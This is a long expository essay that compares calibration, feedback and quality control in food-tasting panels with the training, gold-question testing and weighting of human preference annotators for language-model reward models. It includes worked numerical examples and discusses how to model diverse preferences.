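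Neither conclusion follows from stable averages. Omar, the taster who tires during each session, gives scores that average exactly 5 both early and late, although by the end he can barely tell the lemonades apart. The researchers would have needed to repeat some pairs, or compare people's agreement early and late in the session, to detect such a decline. The readers also spent only 79 seconds on each pair, about 26 minutes in total, and even the people who listened to the answers worked for only about 45 minutes.

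Reading speed alone is hard to interpret. De Langis and colleagues found that annotators who agreed with each other had read slightly faster (315 milliseconds per word) than those who disagreed (338). They suggest that slow reading can reflect indecision.

For *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), annotators compared 60 pairs of stories of about 500 words each, and the researchers logged their times to check for fatigue. Annotators' median times per pair ranged from 108 to 418 seconds, which suggests totals of about two to seven hours. The researchers kept the data from one unusually fast annotator, partly because that person's pace was steady and partly because they were an English major and professional reader. A steady pace is some evidence against growing fatigue, but it doesn't rule out skimming throughout.

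The Setswana tweet project is still the best sign that long annotation work can go wrong. Its later batches had longer runs of identical labels, though fatigue may not have been the cause.

In *Improving Annotator Selection in Active Learning*, Mortágua (2025) simulated annotators whose mood and fatigue varied during the day, and assumed that fatigue lowered their performance by 2% or 4%. A system that took mood and fatigue into account when assigning tasks made fewer labelling errors. This shows that such a system can reduce errors if fatigue lowers performance, but the study didn't measure how much it does so in real annotators.

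### Could stress push raters in one direction?

Ordinary fatigue probably makes choices more random. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose that prolonged stress could also change what raters prefer. They let an answer's score in the Bradley-Terry model depend on the rater's state, s:

P(a rater in state s prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B, s) − r(A, s)))

Here r(A, s) is the score of answer A for a rater in that state. The reward model doesn't know the state, so it learns from an average over all the states in the data. If a fraction f of labels comes from stressed raters, and stress changes their chance of choosing A by δ, then

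overall share for A = share without stress + f × δ

Suppose raters normally split 50/50 between a comforting answer and a practical one, but stressed raters choose the comforting one 65% of the time. If a fifth of the labels come from stressed raters, the comforting answer gets 53% of all labels (0.5 + 0.2 × 0.15).

That share corresponds to a difference of 0.12 in reward. Training can amplify it, depending on the penalty that keeps the language model close to its original behaviour. With a penalty strength of 0.1, ideal training would multiply the odds of the comforting answer by e^(0.12 / 0.1), or 3.3.

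Averaging across raters does not remove the shift, even if they become stressed independently of one another. Shared working conditions also make the data less informative. In one of the paper's illustrations, 1,000 raters work in groups of 200 with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, and provide only as much information as 48 independent raters. The margin of error on a 50% share grows from about 3 percentage points to 14, so a shift of three points would be very hard to see.

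All these numbers are illustrative. The paper offers a hypothesis and an audit plan, and nobody has yet measured such an effect in preference labels.

Its central prediction is that the longer raters are exposed to distressing content, the more they will prefer answers that offer unconditional emotional support. Testing this requires companies' records of what each rater saw and chose. The other four predictions concern the finished language models:

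- The supportive style should be strongest on prompts about trauma or loneliness.
- Models trained by different workforces should differ most on emotional prompts.
- Affected models should comfort more and redirect people to practical help less.
- On borderline prompts, such as those mentioning suicidal thoughts, affected models should offer support more often than a standard refusal.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk would check the models by collecting at least five answers to each of 200 prompts and measuring features such as how early comfort appears in an answer. Their pilot would compare three training stages of the open model Tulu 3 8B. But GPT-4o supplied preference ratings for that model's training, so the pilot can't show how stress affects people. They present it only as a test of their measurements. Even a clear result on a commercial model would be hard to interpret, because the company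 may have made its model comforting on purpose.

An experiment with raters would be more convincing. A developer whose raters already handle distressing prompts could randomly assign them to do so before or after a set of anchor pairs. Everyone would do the same work, so nobody would see extra upsetting material. If stress raised the share choosing the comforting answer from 50% to 65%, about 134 independent judgements in each condition would give an 80% chance of detecting the increase. This would measure only a short-term effect, though, and the hypothesis is mainly about stress that lasts for weeks.

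### Which precautions should annotation projects adopt?

Random order transfers directly and takes almost no effort. Each rater should get their own random sequence of pairs, as Mathur and colleagues recommend, and the software should randomise the position of the answers. Random order also limits the effect of drift. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* presented items from different years in random order, so one annotator's drift between batches affected all years alike and distorted comparisons between years less.

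A Williams square can balance types of work, though not thousands of different pairs that each appear once. If A, B, C and D are blocks of programming, medical, creative and distressing prompts, the four orders in the table give each type an equal share of fresh and tired raters, and each type follows each of the others equally often.

Warm-up items probably transfer too, since both the translation scores and the odour ratings improved with practice. Palate cleansers don't, because they work by removing a physical residue. Based on the headline ratings, mixing in other kinds of task might weaken the influence of the previous item, but nobody seems to have tested this with preference labels.

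Limiting session length makes sense for readers too, but the limits used in tasting don't apply. Twelve olive oils are a lot to taste in one session, but a reader may get through twelve short answers in a few minutes. A developer can find a suitable limit by placing anchor pairs at random near the start and end of a session. If 40 raters each judged six anchor pairs at each end, one day of sessions would give 240 judgements from the start and 240 from the end, enough to detect a fall in the group's accuracy from 80% to 70%.

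## Do training and feedback make raters more accurate or only more alike?

When checks show that a rater's judgements are off, the usual response is more training. Good training makes raters more accurate, but training can also just make them more alike. Agreement rises in both cases, so a panel leader has to compare raters with something outside the group to find out which has happened.

### How tasters learn a scale

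Panel leaders teach scoring in stages. In *Sensory Evaluation of Effervescent Nutritional Supplements*, tasters first learned to match each descriptive term with a sample that represented it. They then ranked four or five samples by intensity before scoring samples on a 10-centimetre line, with a reference sample for each end. The training took an hour a week for four months.

A reference standard is a sample with an agreed score. In *A Standardized Aroma Lexicon and Sensory Wheel*, a study of the Korean soybean paste doenjang, seven experienced tasters trained for about 30 more hours. They discussed the reference samples until they agreed on a score for each. This gives a panel a common scale, but another panel could agree on different scores for the same samples.

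If an experienced panel has already scored the products, a leader can use its average scores as targets for new tasters. Castura, Findlay and Lesschaeve (2005), in *Monitoring calibration of descriptive sensory panels using distance from target measurements*, define two ways to measure how close a taster comes:

distance from target = |score − target|

distance from range = |score − target| − r, or 0 if that is negative

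Here r is how far a score may be from the target and still count as correct. One option is to set r to the smallest difference between two products that the experienced panel could reliably detect. The leader averages either measure over tasters, products and attributes. Dividing by r before averaging allows comparisons between easy and difficult attributes.

Suppose the targets for the three lemonades are 3, 5 and 7, and r is 1.

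| Taster | Scores | Average distance from target | Average distance from range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | 3 5 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Ruth | 4 5 6 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Jan | 5 5 5 | 1.33 | 0.67 |
| Tom | 1 3 5 | 2 | 1 |
| Pia | 7 5 3 | 2.67 | 2 |

Jan, who can't tell the lemonades apart, does better on both measures than Tom, who separates them perfectly but scores everything too low.

### Does immediate feedback help?

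Castura and Findlay work for Compusense, a Canadian company that sells a training method called feedback calibration, which is based on these targets. Tasters score a sample on a computer, which immediately shows them the acceptable range. They can then taste the sample again while looking at the range.

*Feedback calibration* (Findlay, Castura and Lesschaeve, 2007) compared immediate on-screen feedback with conventional training. An experienced panel set the targets by scoring 20 red wines. Sixteen beginners had 20 hours of basic training and were then split at random into two panels of eight. One panel got the immediate feedback, and the other discussed its results with the panel leader after each session. Castura and colleagues report the average distance from target on a 100-point scale over ten training sessions.

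| Session | Immediate feedback | Discussion afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.9 | 18.9 |
| 4 | 14.1 | 13.0 |
| 7 | 10.2 | 9.5 |
| 10 | 8.3 | 8.3 |

Both panels improved a great deal, and immediate feedback was no better than discussion. The discussion panel was slightly closer to the targets in eight of the ten sessions. In the last session, both panels put 60% of their scores within the acceptable range. Immediate feedback may still save the panel leader work, since the software provides it.

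The experiment had no panel that practised without feedback, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from feedback of either kind. Elgaard, Mielby and colleagues (2019), in *A Comparison of Two Sensory Panels*, describe an earlier wine study in which people got better at judging whether two wines were the same, even without being told their results. They also cite research outside food science in which feedback helped, especially when it was immediate and gave the correct answer instead of just "right" or "wrong".

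### Half the training time, compared with what?

In a second experiment, reported in *Use of feedback calibration to reduce the training time for wine panels* (2006), Findlay, Castura and colleagues trained 12 people with experience tasting red wine and 11 with no experience to score white wines. The beginners could reliably tell the wines apart on a full range of attributes after nine sessions, or 22.5 hours, which the researchers call a 49% reduction in training time.

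Neither the article's abstract nor an earlier conference abstract, *Optimizing the proficiency of wine panels trained using feedback calibration* (2004), gives the baseline for the 49%. If 22.5 hours is 49% less, the baseline was about 44 hours. The comparison may be with the conventionally trained red-wine panel mentioned in both abstracts. But that panel had different people tasting different wines, and it might also have been ready after 22.5 hours if anyone had tested it then. The red-wine experiment compared the two methods directly and found no such advantage, so I wouldn't rely on the 49%.

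The white-wine panels set their own target ranges from their average scores and revised them during training. At the end, 69% of the beginners' average scores were within their target ranges, compared with 59% for the experienced panel. This doesn't show that the beginners were more accurate, because each panel was compared with its own targets. The ranges were 90% confidence intervals, which widen when tasters disagree, so a less consistent panel has wider ranges that are easier to meet.

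Castura and Findlay (2018), in *Generating, refining and calibrating targets*, grouped the tasters in the two panels by their average wine scores. The groups matched the panels, so tasters used the scale like their own colleagues. When the tasters were grouped by how well they could distinguish the wines, the groups didn't match the panels. Each panel seems to have had its own scoring habits, but neither was clearly better at distinguishing the wines.

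### Getting closer without tasting better

Castura and colleagues warn that distance from target can give a false impression of improvement. If the targets are all in one part of the scale, tasters can get closer to them just by learning to use that part, without becoming better at telling the products apart.

Suppose three wines have targets of 20, 25 and 30. An untrained taster scores them 30, 50 and 70. These scores rank the wines correctly but miss the targets by an average of 25 points. After feedback, the taster gives all three wines 25. The average error falls to 3.3 points, but the scores no longer show any difference between the wines.

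Distance from range has the same weakness. If r is 10, the same score can be correct for two wines whose targets are as much as 20 points apart.

The red-wine data show why a panel leader needs to test discrimination separately. By the sixth session, the panel with immediate feedback had moved closer to the targets, reducing its distance from 19.9 to 11.5. Yet it could reliably distinguish that day's five wines on only seven of 31 attributes, at the usual 5% level. For honey aroma, the panel was very close to the targets but could not tell the wines apart. Castura and colleagues don't count this as a failure, because the experienced panel hadn't found a difference between those wines either. For pungent flavour, the panel was far from the targets, but nearly half of the total error came from one taster who was using a different part of the scale.

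Tasters can also get closer to the targets by remembering them. The feedback covered only ten wines, five in each session, so each wine came up about five times. Someone who recognised a wine could repeat the scores the software had shown earlier. A panel leader can rule this out only by testing people without feedback on products they haven't tasted in training.

*Suspending continual feedback and its effect on panel performance* (Findlay, Castura and Lesschaeve, 2003) describes such a test. After the fourth, sixth, eighth and tenth training sessions, both panels scored five unfamiliar wines without feedback. This was the most informative part of the experiment, but the summary states only that the results "provided insights" and gives no figures, so it is unclear how much of the improvement lasted once the feedback stopped.

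Training can improve the senses themselves, but the gains may be narrow. According to the review *How we learn to like*, a month of training made people more sensitive to the smell they practised with but not to another smell. In another experiment, repeated tests with benzaldehyde slightly increased women's sensitivity to a similar cherry-like smell, but not to a banana-like one.

### Beer panels that agreed on the wrong answer

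Elgaard and colleagues tested what happens when a panel sets its own targets. They randomly divided 17 people with some tasting experience into two panels and trained both with immediate feedback in nine one-hour sessions. One panel had fixed targets from expert beer tasters, while the other's targets were its own average scores from the previous session.

The panel with its own targets looked better by most internal measures. Its members scored closer to their targets and to each other throughout training. In the final test, which had no feedback, they also repeated their own scores more closely on nine of 11 attributes.

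But the panel's scores weren't getting closer to the experts'. For one beer, Jacobsen, only the panel's sweetness scores moved towards the expert targets, and the rest stayed where they were or moved away. The panel with fixed targets moved closer on all but two attributes. The experts scored another beer, Carlsberg, at 60 for maltiness. The panel with fixed targets moved towards that score, while the other panel settled between 30 and 35.

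Both panels had similar F-values, so they told the beers apart about equally well. But F measures the differences between beers relative to error, and the panel with its own targets had smaller errors, so it probably also scored the beers closer together. Like Ruth, its members may have become more repeatable partly by using less of the scale.

The comparison warrants caution because the panels were small and the one with fixed targets trained in the morning, when few people want to drink beer. The two panels also produced very similar overall maps of how the beers compared, so the wrong targets did little harm to those comparisons. Elgaard and colleagues still recommend fixed targets where they exist, because a panel that follows its own average could drift further with every session.

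*Effect of Product Involvement on Panels' Vocabulary Generation* also found that training affected likeness and accuracy differently. Before training, a panel of craft beer drinkers and a panel of non-drinkers judged the similarities between beers differently. After training they no longer did, but only the craft beer drinkers had become significantly better at identifying attributes.

### Choosing annotators who think like the developer

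Developers start making annotators alike before the work begins. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) describes how OpenAI selected annotators for InstructGPT partly by how often they agreed with its researchers, with a flexible minimum of 75%. The researchers also answered questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room. They acknowledged that they were aligning the model with their own preferences.

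For that purpose, agreement with the researchers is the same as accuracy. If a developer instead wants to know what users prefer, the same test may reject people whose tastes are common among users but not among researchers.

A short test is also unreliable. Suppose candidates judge 20 pairs and must match the researchers on at least 15 to pass. Someone who would match them on 70% of all pairs passes 42% of the time, while someone who would match them on 80% fails 20% of the time. People who pass will tend to do worse later than they did on the test, because some of them were lucky, and a manager could mistake this decline for drift.

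Shared instructions don't guarantee agreement either. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 AI answers using the same calibrated scoring guide. Their agreement on the guide's eight factors ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, where 1 is perfect agreement. Part of the disagreement arose because some raters were consistently harsher than others, by up to 1.69 points on a five-point scale. Having them choose between two answers instead would have removed that part. The study had no group without the guide, so the psychiatrists might have agreed even less without it.

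### Has anyone tested feedback on preference annotators?

Researchers don't seem to have published a randomized trial comparing annotators of language model answers who got feedback with annotators who got none. The closest experiment involves a simple driving game.

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, asked people to compare short routes in which a car could collect coins and reach a goal. They trained some people to favour the route that had earned more points so far, and others to favour the route with better decisions. Each group's choices then closely matched the rule it had learned.

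This shows that training can change how people choose. But the training worked for both rules, which sometimes favour different routes, so closer agreement with a rule isn't evidence that the rule is right. In a follow-up, the researchers asked people to apply what they had learned to a new kind of task, and their choices no longer followed one rule. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect the training was too tiring. Annotators face new kinds of prompts all the time, so training them on a few examples may not prepare them for those prompts.

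Rewording the question, which takes far less effort than training, also moved people's choices towards the intended rule, though the effect was significant only for some rules in some settings.

A trial with real annotators would be fairly cheap. A developer could randomly choose 20 of 40 annotators to get feedback on practice pairs. All 40 would then judge 12 new pairs in which one answer contains a planted factual error. That would give 240 judgements per group, enough to detect a rise in accuracy from 70% to 80% if annotators don't differ too much in skill. The developer should also include pairs that differ only in style. If feedback raised agreement on those pairs but not accuracy on the pairs with errors, it would only have made the annotators more alike.

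Such feedback belongs in training sessions. ASTM's *Standard Guide for Communication of Assessor and Panel Performance* (2023), which has since had a new edition, advises panel leaders not to give immediate feedback while collecting data, because it can bias the results. An annotator who learns the majority's choice after every label will soon start predicting that choice. The guide also doesn't apply to consumer panels, whose preferences may have no target to match.

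### Paying for correct answers

Gold questions are the same kind of item as the anchors that reveal drift, but many projects also use them to decide who gets paid. Liu, Cai and colleagues analyse this as a game between a company and an annotator. The company can't see how much effort the annotator makes, so it estimates this from the gold questions and pays a bonus if the estimate is high enough. The annotator knows the rules and chooses the level of effort that best balances pay against work.

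More gold questions help less than we might expect, because the annotator adapts to them. Suppose the bonus requires 80% correct answers. With ten gold questions, someone who relaxes from 95% accuracy to 88% lowers their chance of a bonus from 99% to 89%. With 100 questions, the same change lowers it by less than one percentage point. A longer test measures effort more precisely, but it also lets an annotator safely do just a little more than the minimum.

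Liu and colleagues prove that because annotators adapt to the test, the company's loss from not seeing their effort shrinks only in proportion to 1/√(n log n), where n is the number of gold questions. Going from ten questions to 100 reduces the loss by a factor of about 4.5. If annotators didn't adapt, the risk of misjudging them would fall exponentially with n. The proof assumes that annotators dislike risk and know how the test works.

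To find suitable questions, Liu and colleagues use an existing reward model and select the pairs on which it is most certain. On most of the six datasets they checked, the model's choice matched the recorded choice in over 90% of the tenth of pairs on which it was most certain. This method is convenient, but it rewards annotators for agreeing with an earlier model. If that model strongly favours cautious answers, for example, annotators may learn to pick whichever answer refuses the request. Their scores on gold questions would rise even though they were reading less carefully, just as a taster's scores can rise from learning which part of the scale to use.

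Liu and colleagues tested gold questions on 90 people recruited online. Each person chose the safer answer in nine pairs, two of which were gold questions, and could earn a bonus worth half the basic payment by answering both gold questions correctly. Half the participants saw gold questions that looked like the others, while the rest saw gold questions that included an instruction on which answer to select.

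| Type of gold question | Accuracy on other pairs, passed | Accuracy on other pairs, failed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| looks like an ordinary question | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| tells people what to select | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

People who passed did better on the other seven pairs, so both types of question helped identify careful annotators. The researchers conclude that disguised questions do this better. That makes sense, but the gaps differ by only 4.1 points. With 45 people in each half and seven pairs per person, the margin of error on that difference is at least ten points.

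The experiment also doesn't show that the bonus made anyone more careful, because everyone was offered one. A third group with the same total pay but no bonus would have tested this.

Another option is to check whether annotators are consistent with themselves, which requires no correct answers. Liu and colleagues mention earlier work that monitors annotators this way. But if pay depended on consistency, annotators would have a reason to follow a simple rule, such as always choosing the longer answer.

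### Retrain, discount or remove?

A manager who finds an unreliable annotator can retrain them, give their labels less weight or remove them. ASTM's guide says that panel leaders should explain at the start that poor performance may lead to extra training or dismissal.

For tasters, retraining is common practice and has the best evidence. In *Effects of Cognitive Style and Evaluation Context on Hedonic and Sensory Perception*, for example, inconsistent tasters got more feedback and more practice with reference samples. But retraining works better for some tasters than others. After ten sessions in the red-wine experiment, the best taster was within the range for 90% of scores and the worst for only 40%. Retraining also doesn't correct labels an annotator has already produced.

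A developer can give less weight to old labels at any time. The earlier tests of reliability models suggest that the gains are small unless many raters are spammers.

Removing annotators who fail gold questions can waste useful labels. Suppose a third of annotators are like those who failed the disguised gold questions. If a fully attentive person would get every clear pair right, then in the guessing model, careful annotators pay attention 84% of the time (2 × 0.922 − 1) and the others 62%. The next table shows how many labels from careful annotators would be as useful as 100 labels from the whole group, for pairs of similar quality. The last column assumes instead that the less careful third guesses every time.

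| Response | A third are less careful | A third guess every time |
|---|---|---|
| keep everyone and count all labels equally | 83 | 44 |
| keep everyone and weight labels by reliability | 85 | 67 |
| remove the third | 67 | 67 |
| replace the third with careful annotators | 100 | 100 |

Removing the third of annotators without replacing them helps a lot if they guess, but is worse than doing nothing if they are only less careful. Weighting is never worse than removal here, but it requires the developer to know how reliable each annotator is. Two gold questions aren't enough to measure that, since someone who guesses will pass both a quarter of the time.

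A developer also can't judge the removal of raters by whether agreement improves, because removing people who disagree tends to raise it. In the earlier group of ten perfectly consistent raters, three preferred longer answers. Removing those three would raise agreement between raters from 77% to 100% without making anyone's judgement more accurate. Similarly, Ghafouri and colleagues claim that filtering flipped 18.6% of verdicts, but that figure doesn't show whether the new verdicts were better.

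No trial in preference annotation has compared down-weighting an annotator's labels, retraining the annotator, and removing them. A cautious manager would therefore start with the step that is easiest to undo, reducing the weight of the annotator's recent labels. They could then retrain the annotator and test them on new pairs with clear answers. If the annotator still does no better than chance, removing them loses little.

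## Which disagreements should calibration leave alone?

Retraining an annotator makes sense only if the annotator was wrong. Pia, one of the eight imaginary tasters, scored the sweetness of the lemonades 7, 5 and 3, from least to most sugar. Those scores are wrong, and a panel leader should correct them. But if Pia had given the same scores for how much she *liked* each lemonade, they would mean that she prefers less sugar, and there would be nothing to correct.

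### Why trained tasters don't say what they like

Sensory scientists avoid this confusion by having trained panels describe products and untrained consumers say what they like. Heintz and Kader write in *Procedures for the Sensory Evaluation of Horticultural Crops* (1983) that the most common mistake in sensory testing is asking a laboratory panel for its preference. Such a panel has 12 to 25 members, chosen because they notice small differences and work near the laboratory. They aren't typical shoppers, and tasting coded samples in a booth is unlike buying fruit at a market.

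Training makes panelists even less typical. The International Olive Council's *Method for the Organoleptic Assessment of Virgin Olive Oil* (2024) instructs tasters to set aside their personal tastes and report only what they perceive. Perfumer & Flavorist (2016) describes a company panel of 20 women with a strict rule against asking them how much they like a product, partly because the panel needs one clear task.

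Liking tests also need more people, typically over 100 according to *A methodological review in sensory analyses of chicken meat*. If 60% of customers prefer product A, a panel of ten has a 37% chance of showing no majority for A. With 100 people, the chance is about 3%.

Published studies don't always follow the division. Djekic, Lorenzo and colleagues (2021), in *Review on characteristics of trained sensory panels in food science*, examined 179 trained panels reported in 16 journals within a year and found liking tests in 15% of the papers. Some of those papers may have recruited separate consumers, so the true rate of violations could be lower. *Optimising a Functional Beverage from Quinoa and Cherimoya Mixtures* describes a panel that mixed the two roles. The researchers trained ten volunteers with a talk and a practice drink, called them a consumer panel, and used their liking scores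 to find the best recipe. The group was too small to represent consumers and had too little training to serve as a descriptive panel.

In *Trained vs. consumer panels for analytical testing*, Ares and Varela argue that consumers can describe products, contrary to the traditional view, but agree that trained tasters can't represent consumers. Individual consumers use scales very differently, yet their average scores often show the same differences between products as a trained panel's. By analogy, a developer might get usable descriptions of a model's answers from a large untrained crowd, but shouldn't expect a small trained team to represent the public's preferences.

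### Can a preference be wrong?

The sensory rule suggests an argument against calibrating preference annotators:

1. Calibration moves judgements towards a target.
2. Liking has no target outside the person who does the liking.
3. Preference labels partly record liking.
4. Calibrating preference labels can therefore erase real differences between people.

Training needs a target because the trainer has to tell annotators which answer to pick, but a manager can make them more consistent without one. Suppose an annotator who prefers short answers picks them 70% of the time when tired and 90% when rested. Shorter sessions would bring the labels closer to the annotator's own taste.

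Annotators can reasonably prefer different answers, but they can also be mistaken about what they are choosing. Someone who likes an answer may change their mind on learning that it cites a nonexistent court case. Calibration can reasonably aim for the choice they would make with this information, which is still their own. A manager could abuse this idea by deciding that all annotators would prefer short answers if they thought harder. It is safer to tell annotators the missing fact and let them choose again.

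How much a label reflects the annotator's liking depends on the prompt. For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) had 25 people judge each of 500 pairs of answers to open-ended requests, which have no single right answer. The annotators often disagreed, and for some pairs their votes were spread almost evenly over the options. Some of this disagreement may be noise, but liking surely matters more in choosing between two metaphors than in choosing the correct date of a battle.

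The instructions matter too. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* quotes Anthropic as saying that it largely let its annotators use their own intuitions about what was helpful or harmful. A manager who later calibrated those annotators would have to invent a target for them.

Calibration can change such labels, as the experiment with the driving game showed. Suppose 60% of users and 15 of 25 annotators prefer a playful answer to a sober one. If a calibration meeting persuades five of the other ten annotators to switch, the vote becomes 20 to 5, and the score difference that a reward model learns rises from 0.41 to 1.39, even though users' preferences haven't changed.

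The argument therefore holds for open-ended prompts and for training that tells people what to choose. It doesn't rule out rest breaks or correcting factual mistakes.

### Olive oil has a right answer

Many annotators apply a written guideline as well as their own taste, which makes them more like the panels that grade olive oil or coffee. These panels judge quality as defined in a specification.

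Eight to 12 tasters score an olive oil's fruitiness and defects, such as rancid or musty flavours, on a 10-centimetre line. The panel leader then uses the median scores for fruitiness and the strongest defect to look up the oil's grade.

| Grade | Strongest defect (median) | Fruitiness (median) |
|---|---|---|
| extra virgin | 0 | above 0 |
| virgin | above 0, up to 3.5 | above 0 |
| ordinary virgin | above 3.5, up to 6 | any |
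| ordinary virgin | up to 3.5 | 0 |
| lampante | above 6 | any |

Under the specification, an oil can still be extra virgin if four of nine tasters notice a rancid flavour and five don't, because the median rancidity score is 0. If the scores that decide the grade vary too much, the panel has to taste the oil again.

The International Olive Council's *Guide for the Selection, Training and Quality Control of Virgin Olive Oil* (2024) sets a demanding entrance test. Candidates smell a row of 12 glasses that contain less and less of a flavour. They leave the room while the panel leader removes one glass, then must return it to its place. They do this four times for each of four flavours. The leader rejects anyone who misses by more than three places, then squares each remaining candidate's errors and rejects those whose total is above 34. A candidate who was one place off every time would score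 16 and pass, while one who was two places off in nine of the 16 tests would score at least 36 and fail. Successful candidates then train for about 40 hours, using oils with established scores.

The panel as a whole needs approval too. The International Olive Council tests panels every year, and its recognition lasts from 1 December to 30 November. EU countries can also approve panels for official checks, and the European Commission's *Revised List of Approved Panels* (2025) states that these panels must meet the tasting method's requirements. AOCS, a professional society for the chemistry of fats and oils, offers another check by sending out four test oils every quarter. More than 120 panel leaders from 33 countries joined a workshop in September 2025, where each panel assessed over 28 oils, according to the Olive Oil World Congress' *IOC reinforces global olive oil standards* (2025).

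After the International Olive Council adopted its tasting method in 1987, critics complained that different panels gave different assessments. Coffee has a similar system, in which a batch earns a special grade if its attributes fall within set ranges. In 2021, candidates for coffee grader certification had to pass 22 exams, according to *Sensory Panel Performance Evaluation*.

Olive oil producers can also appeal. If a panel doesn't confirm the grade on the label, the producer can ask two other panels to test the oil, and the grade stands if both confirm it. Suppose each panel independently makes a mistake 10% of the time and producers always appeal. A genuine extra virgin oil would lose its grade 1.9% of the time (0.1 × 0.19). An oil that doesn't deserve the grade would keep it 10.9% of the time (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01), usually because the first panel wrongly confirmed it. A developer who sent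 disputed labels to two other teams would have to decide which kind of mistake matters more.

### A specification isn't a preference

Even a perfect grading panel can't tell a company what people like. Ares and Varela cite a 2011 study by Delgado and Guinard in which most consumers' liking of oils didn't match the experts' quality ratings. Defects such as fusty, musty and rancid flavours made people like the oils more. Similarly, a reward model trained on labels from a strict guideline learns the guideline's standards, which may differ from users' preferences.

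Annotation guidelines also leave more room for judgement than the olive oil specification does. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* gives the example of a tired user who asks for health advice. One annotator may care most about accuracy, another about referring the user to a doctor, and another about reducing anxiety. These aims are all reasonable, but they can lead to different choices. A guideline that ranked them would give calibration a target, though the developer would have chosen the ranking.

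To see how often principles settle a choice, the researchers had GPT-4o compare answers from two safety datasets, HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, on 21 principles. In 15–20% of pairs, at least two principles favoured different answers. When at least one principle favoured an answer and none conflicted with it, the human annotators still picked the other answer 28.9% of the time in HH-RLHF and 14.4% in PKU-SafeRLHF.

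The researchers call these choices arbitrary, which seems too harsh. The 21 principles came from another project, so they weren't the annotators' own instructions. The "consensus" may also be one principle that favours an answer and 20 that favour neither. An annotator could then easily have had a good reason that wasn't on the list. And GPT-4o may have judged some pairs wrongly.

Two reward models that the researchers trained on HH-RLHF contradicted the principles in about 22–23% of cases, less often than the annotators did. Perhaps some of the annotators' contradictions were random errors that averaged out in training. The rest may reflect tastes that many annotators share and the principles don't cover, or mistakes that GPT-4o makes regularly. Calibration would be appropriate for the random errors, but not necessarily for the shared tastes.

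### How food companies map different tastes

Food companies expect consumers to differ and try to find out how. One method, preference mapping, links consumers' liking to a trained panel's descriptions. *Predicting Consumer Preference*, a page from the spice company McCormick, explains that analysts can combine the two kinds of data to help identify what drives liking.

Suppose a trained panel scores the sweetness of the three lemonades as 3, 5 and 7. Consumers then rate how much they like each one, and the analyst fits a separate line relating each consumer's liking to the panel's sweetness scores. Consumers with similar lines form a segment.

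| Consumers | Least sugar | Moderate | Most sugar | Change in liking per point of sweetness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| half | 4 | 6 | 8 | +1 |
| other half | 8 | 6 | 4 | −1 |
| average | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |

The averages suggest that sugar doesn't matter, although every consumer cares about it. The company could sell two lemonades.

A straight line doesn't suit everyone. Someone who likes moderate sweetness best might rate the lemonades 7, 9 and 7, which gives a slope of zero and looks like indifference. Analysts can handle this with an ideal-point model, in which liking falls as a product gets further from the consumer's ideal:

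liking = highest liking − k × (sweetness − ideal sweetness)²

With a highest liking of 9, an ideal of 5 and a k of 0.5, this gives 7, 9 and 7.

Segments can also appear by chance. Suppose consumers have no preference and their ratings vary randomly with a standard deviation of 2. If the analyst splits them into two segments by whether their slopes are positive or negative, the average slopes will be about +0.56 and −0.56. In a second round of ratings, both averages would be close to zero, showing that neither segment is real.

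Preference mapping could work for annotation even when annotators judge different pairs. Software can measure the difference in length between any two answers, so an analyst can estimate how much each annotator favours long ones. MultiPref has an average of 184 labels per annotator. With that many labels, the estimate for someone who picked the longer answer 65% of the time would have a margin of error of about seven percentage points. As with estimates of reliability, the developer should assign pairs randomly. People would need to score other attributes, such as accuracy, before an analyst could use them this way.

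### One score for two groups

A model that gives each answer a single score has the same problem as an average liking score for lemonade. Suppose ten raters compare a brief, a medium and a long answer. Five want speed and five want detail, and each rater always picks the answer they like more.

| Raters | Brief | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| five who want speed | 8 | 7 | 4 |
| five who want detail | 4 | 7 | 8 |
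| average liking | 6 | 7 | 6 |

Every comparison ends in a 5–5 vote, so the Bradley-Terry model gives all three answers the same score and predicts 50% for every pair. The training penalty stays at 0.69 per label. Raters who tossed coins would produce the same results on average, but showing raters the same pairs again would distinguish the two cases.

The single score also doesn't reflect that everyone quite likes the medium answer. Graded labels would help, because the raters who want speed would call the brief answer only slightly better than the medium one, but the medium answer much better than the long one. Less consistent raters would help too. If their choices followed the Bradley-Terry model with these liking scores, the raters who want speed would pick the brief answer over the medium one 73% of the time, and the other group would do so 5% of the time. The medium answer would then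 win 61% of the votes against the brief one.

A developer could train a reward model with separate scores for each group. This could bring the penalty in the example close to zero, but the developer would have to find the groups and then work out which one a new user belongs to. Jiang and colleagues note that much work on diverse preferences sorts people by characteristics such as demographics, personality or culture, and they argue for modelling individuals instead. Two people of the same age and nationality may well want answers of different lengths. Grouping people by their own choices avoids assuming that people who share such characteristics also share preferences, but it requires several choices from each person.

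Another solution is to represent the distribution of preferences. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* proposes a set of reward models in which the share that scores one answer above another matches the share of annotators who prefer it. In the example, one model that scores brief answers higher and one that scores long answers higher would reproduce the 5–5 votes, but they would fit the coin-tossers equally well. The method doesn't use annotators' identities, so it can preserve a split vote without showing whether the split reflects real differences in preference.

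Jiang and colleagues tested whether existing reward models cope with disagreement. The models' scores correlated less with average human ratings when people disagreed about the answers or when the answers received similar ratings to one another. They conclude that the models are poorly calibrated for such answers. That may be true, but correlations tend to fall whenever the human averages are close together, even if the model is equally accurate. They could have allowed for this by checking how well the average of half the annotators predicts the average of the other half on the same answers.

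With either kind of reward model, the developer still has to decide what to do about a real split. They could let users choose a style, try to infer one from each user's messages, or give everyone the medium answer.

### Should different people judge accuracy and preference?

A developer could divide the work as food companies do. Trained raters would judge attributes that have a right answer, such as whether the claims are true or the code runs. The developer would calibrate these raters with reference examples and anchors. A separate, broad sample of people would say which response they prefer, and the developer would check only that they were paying attention.

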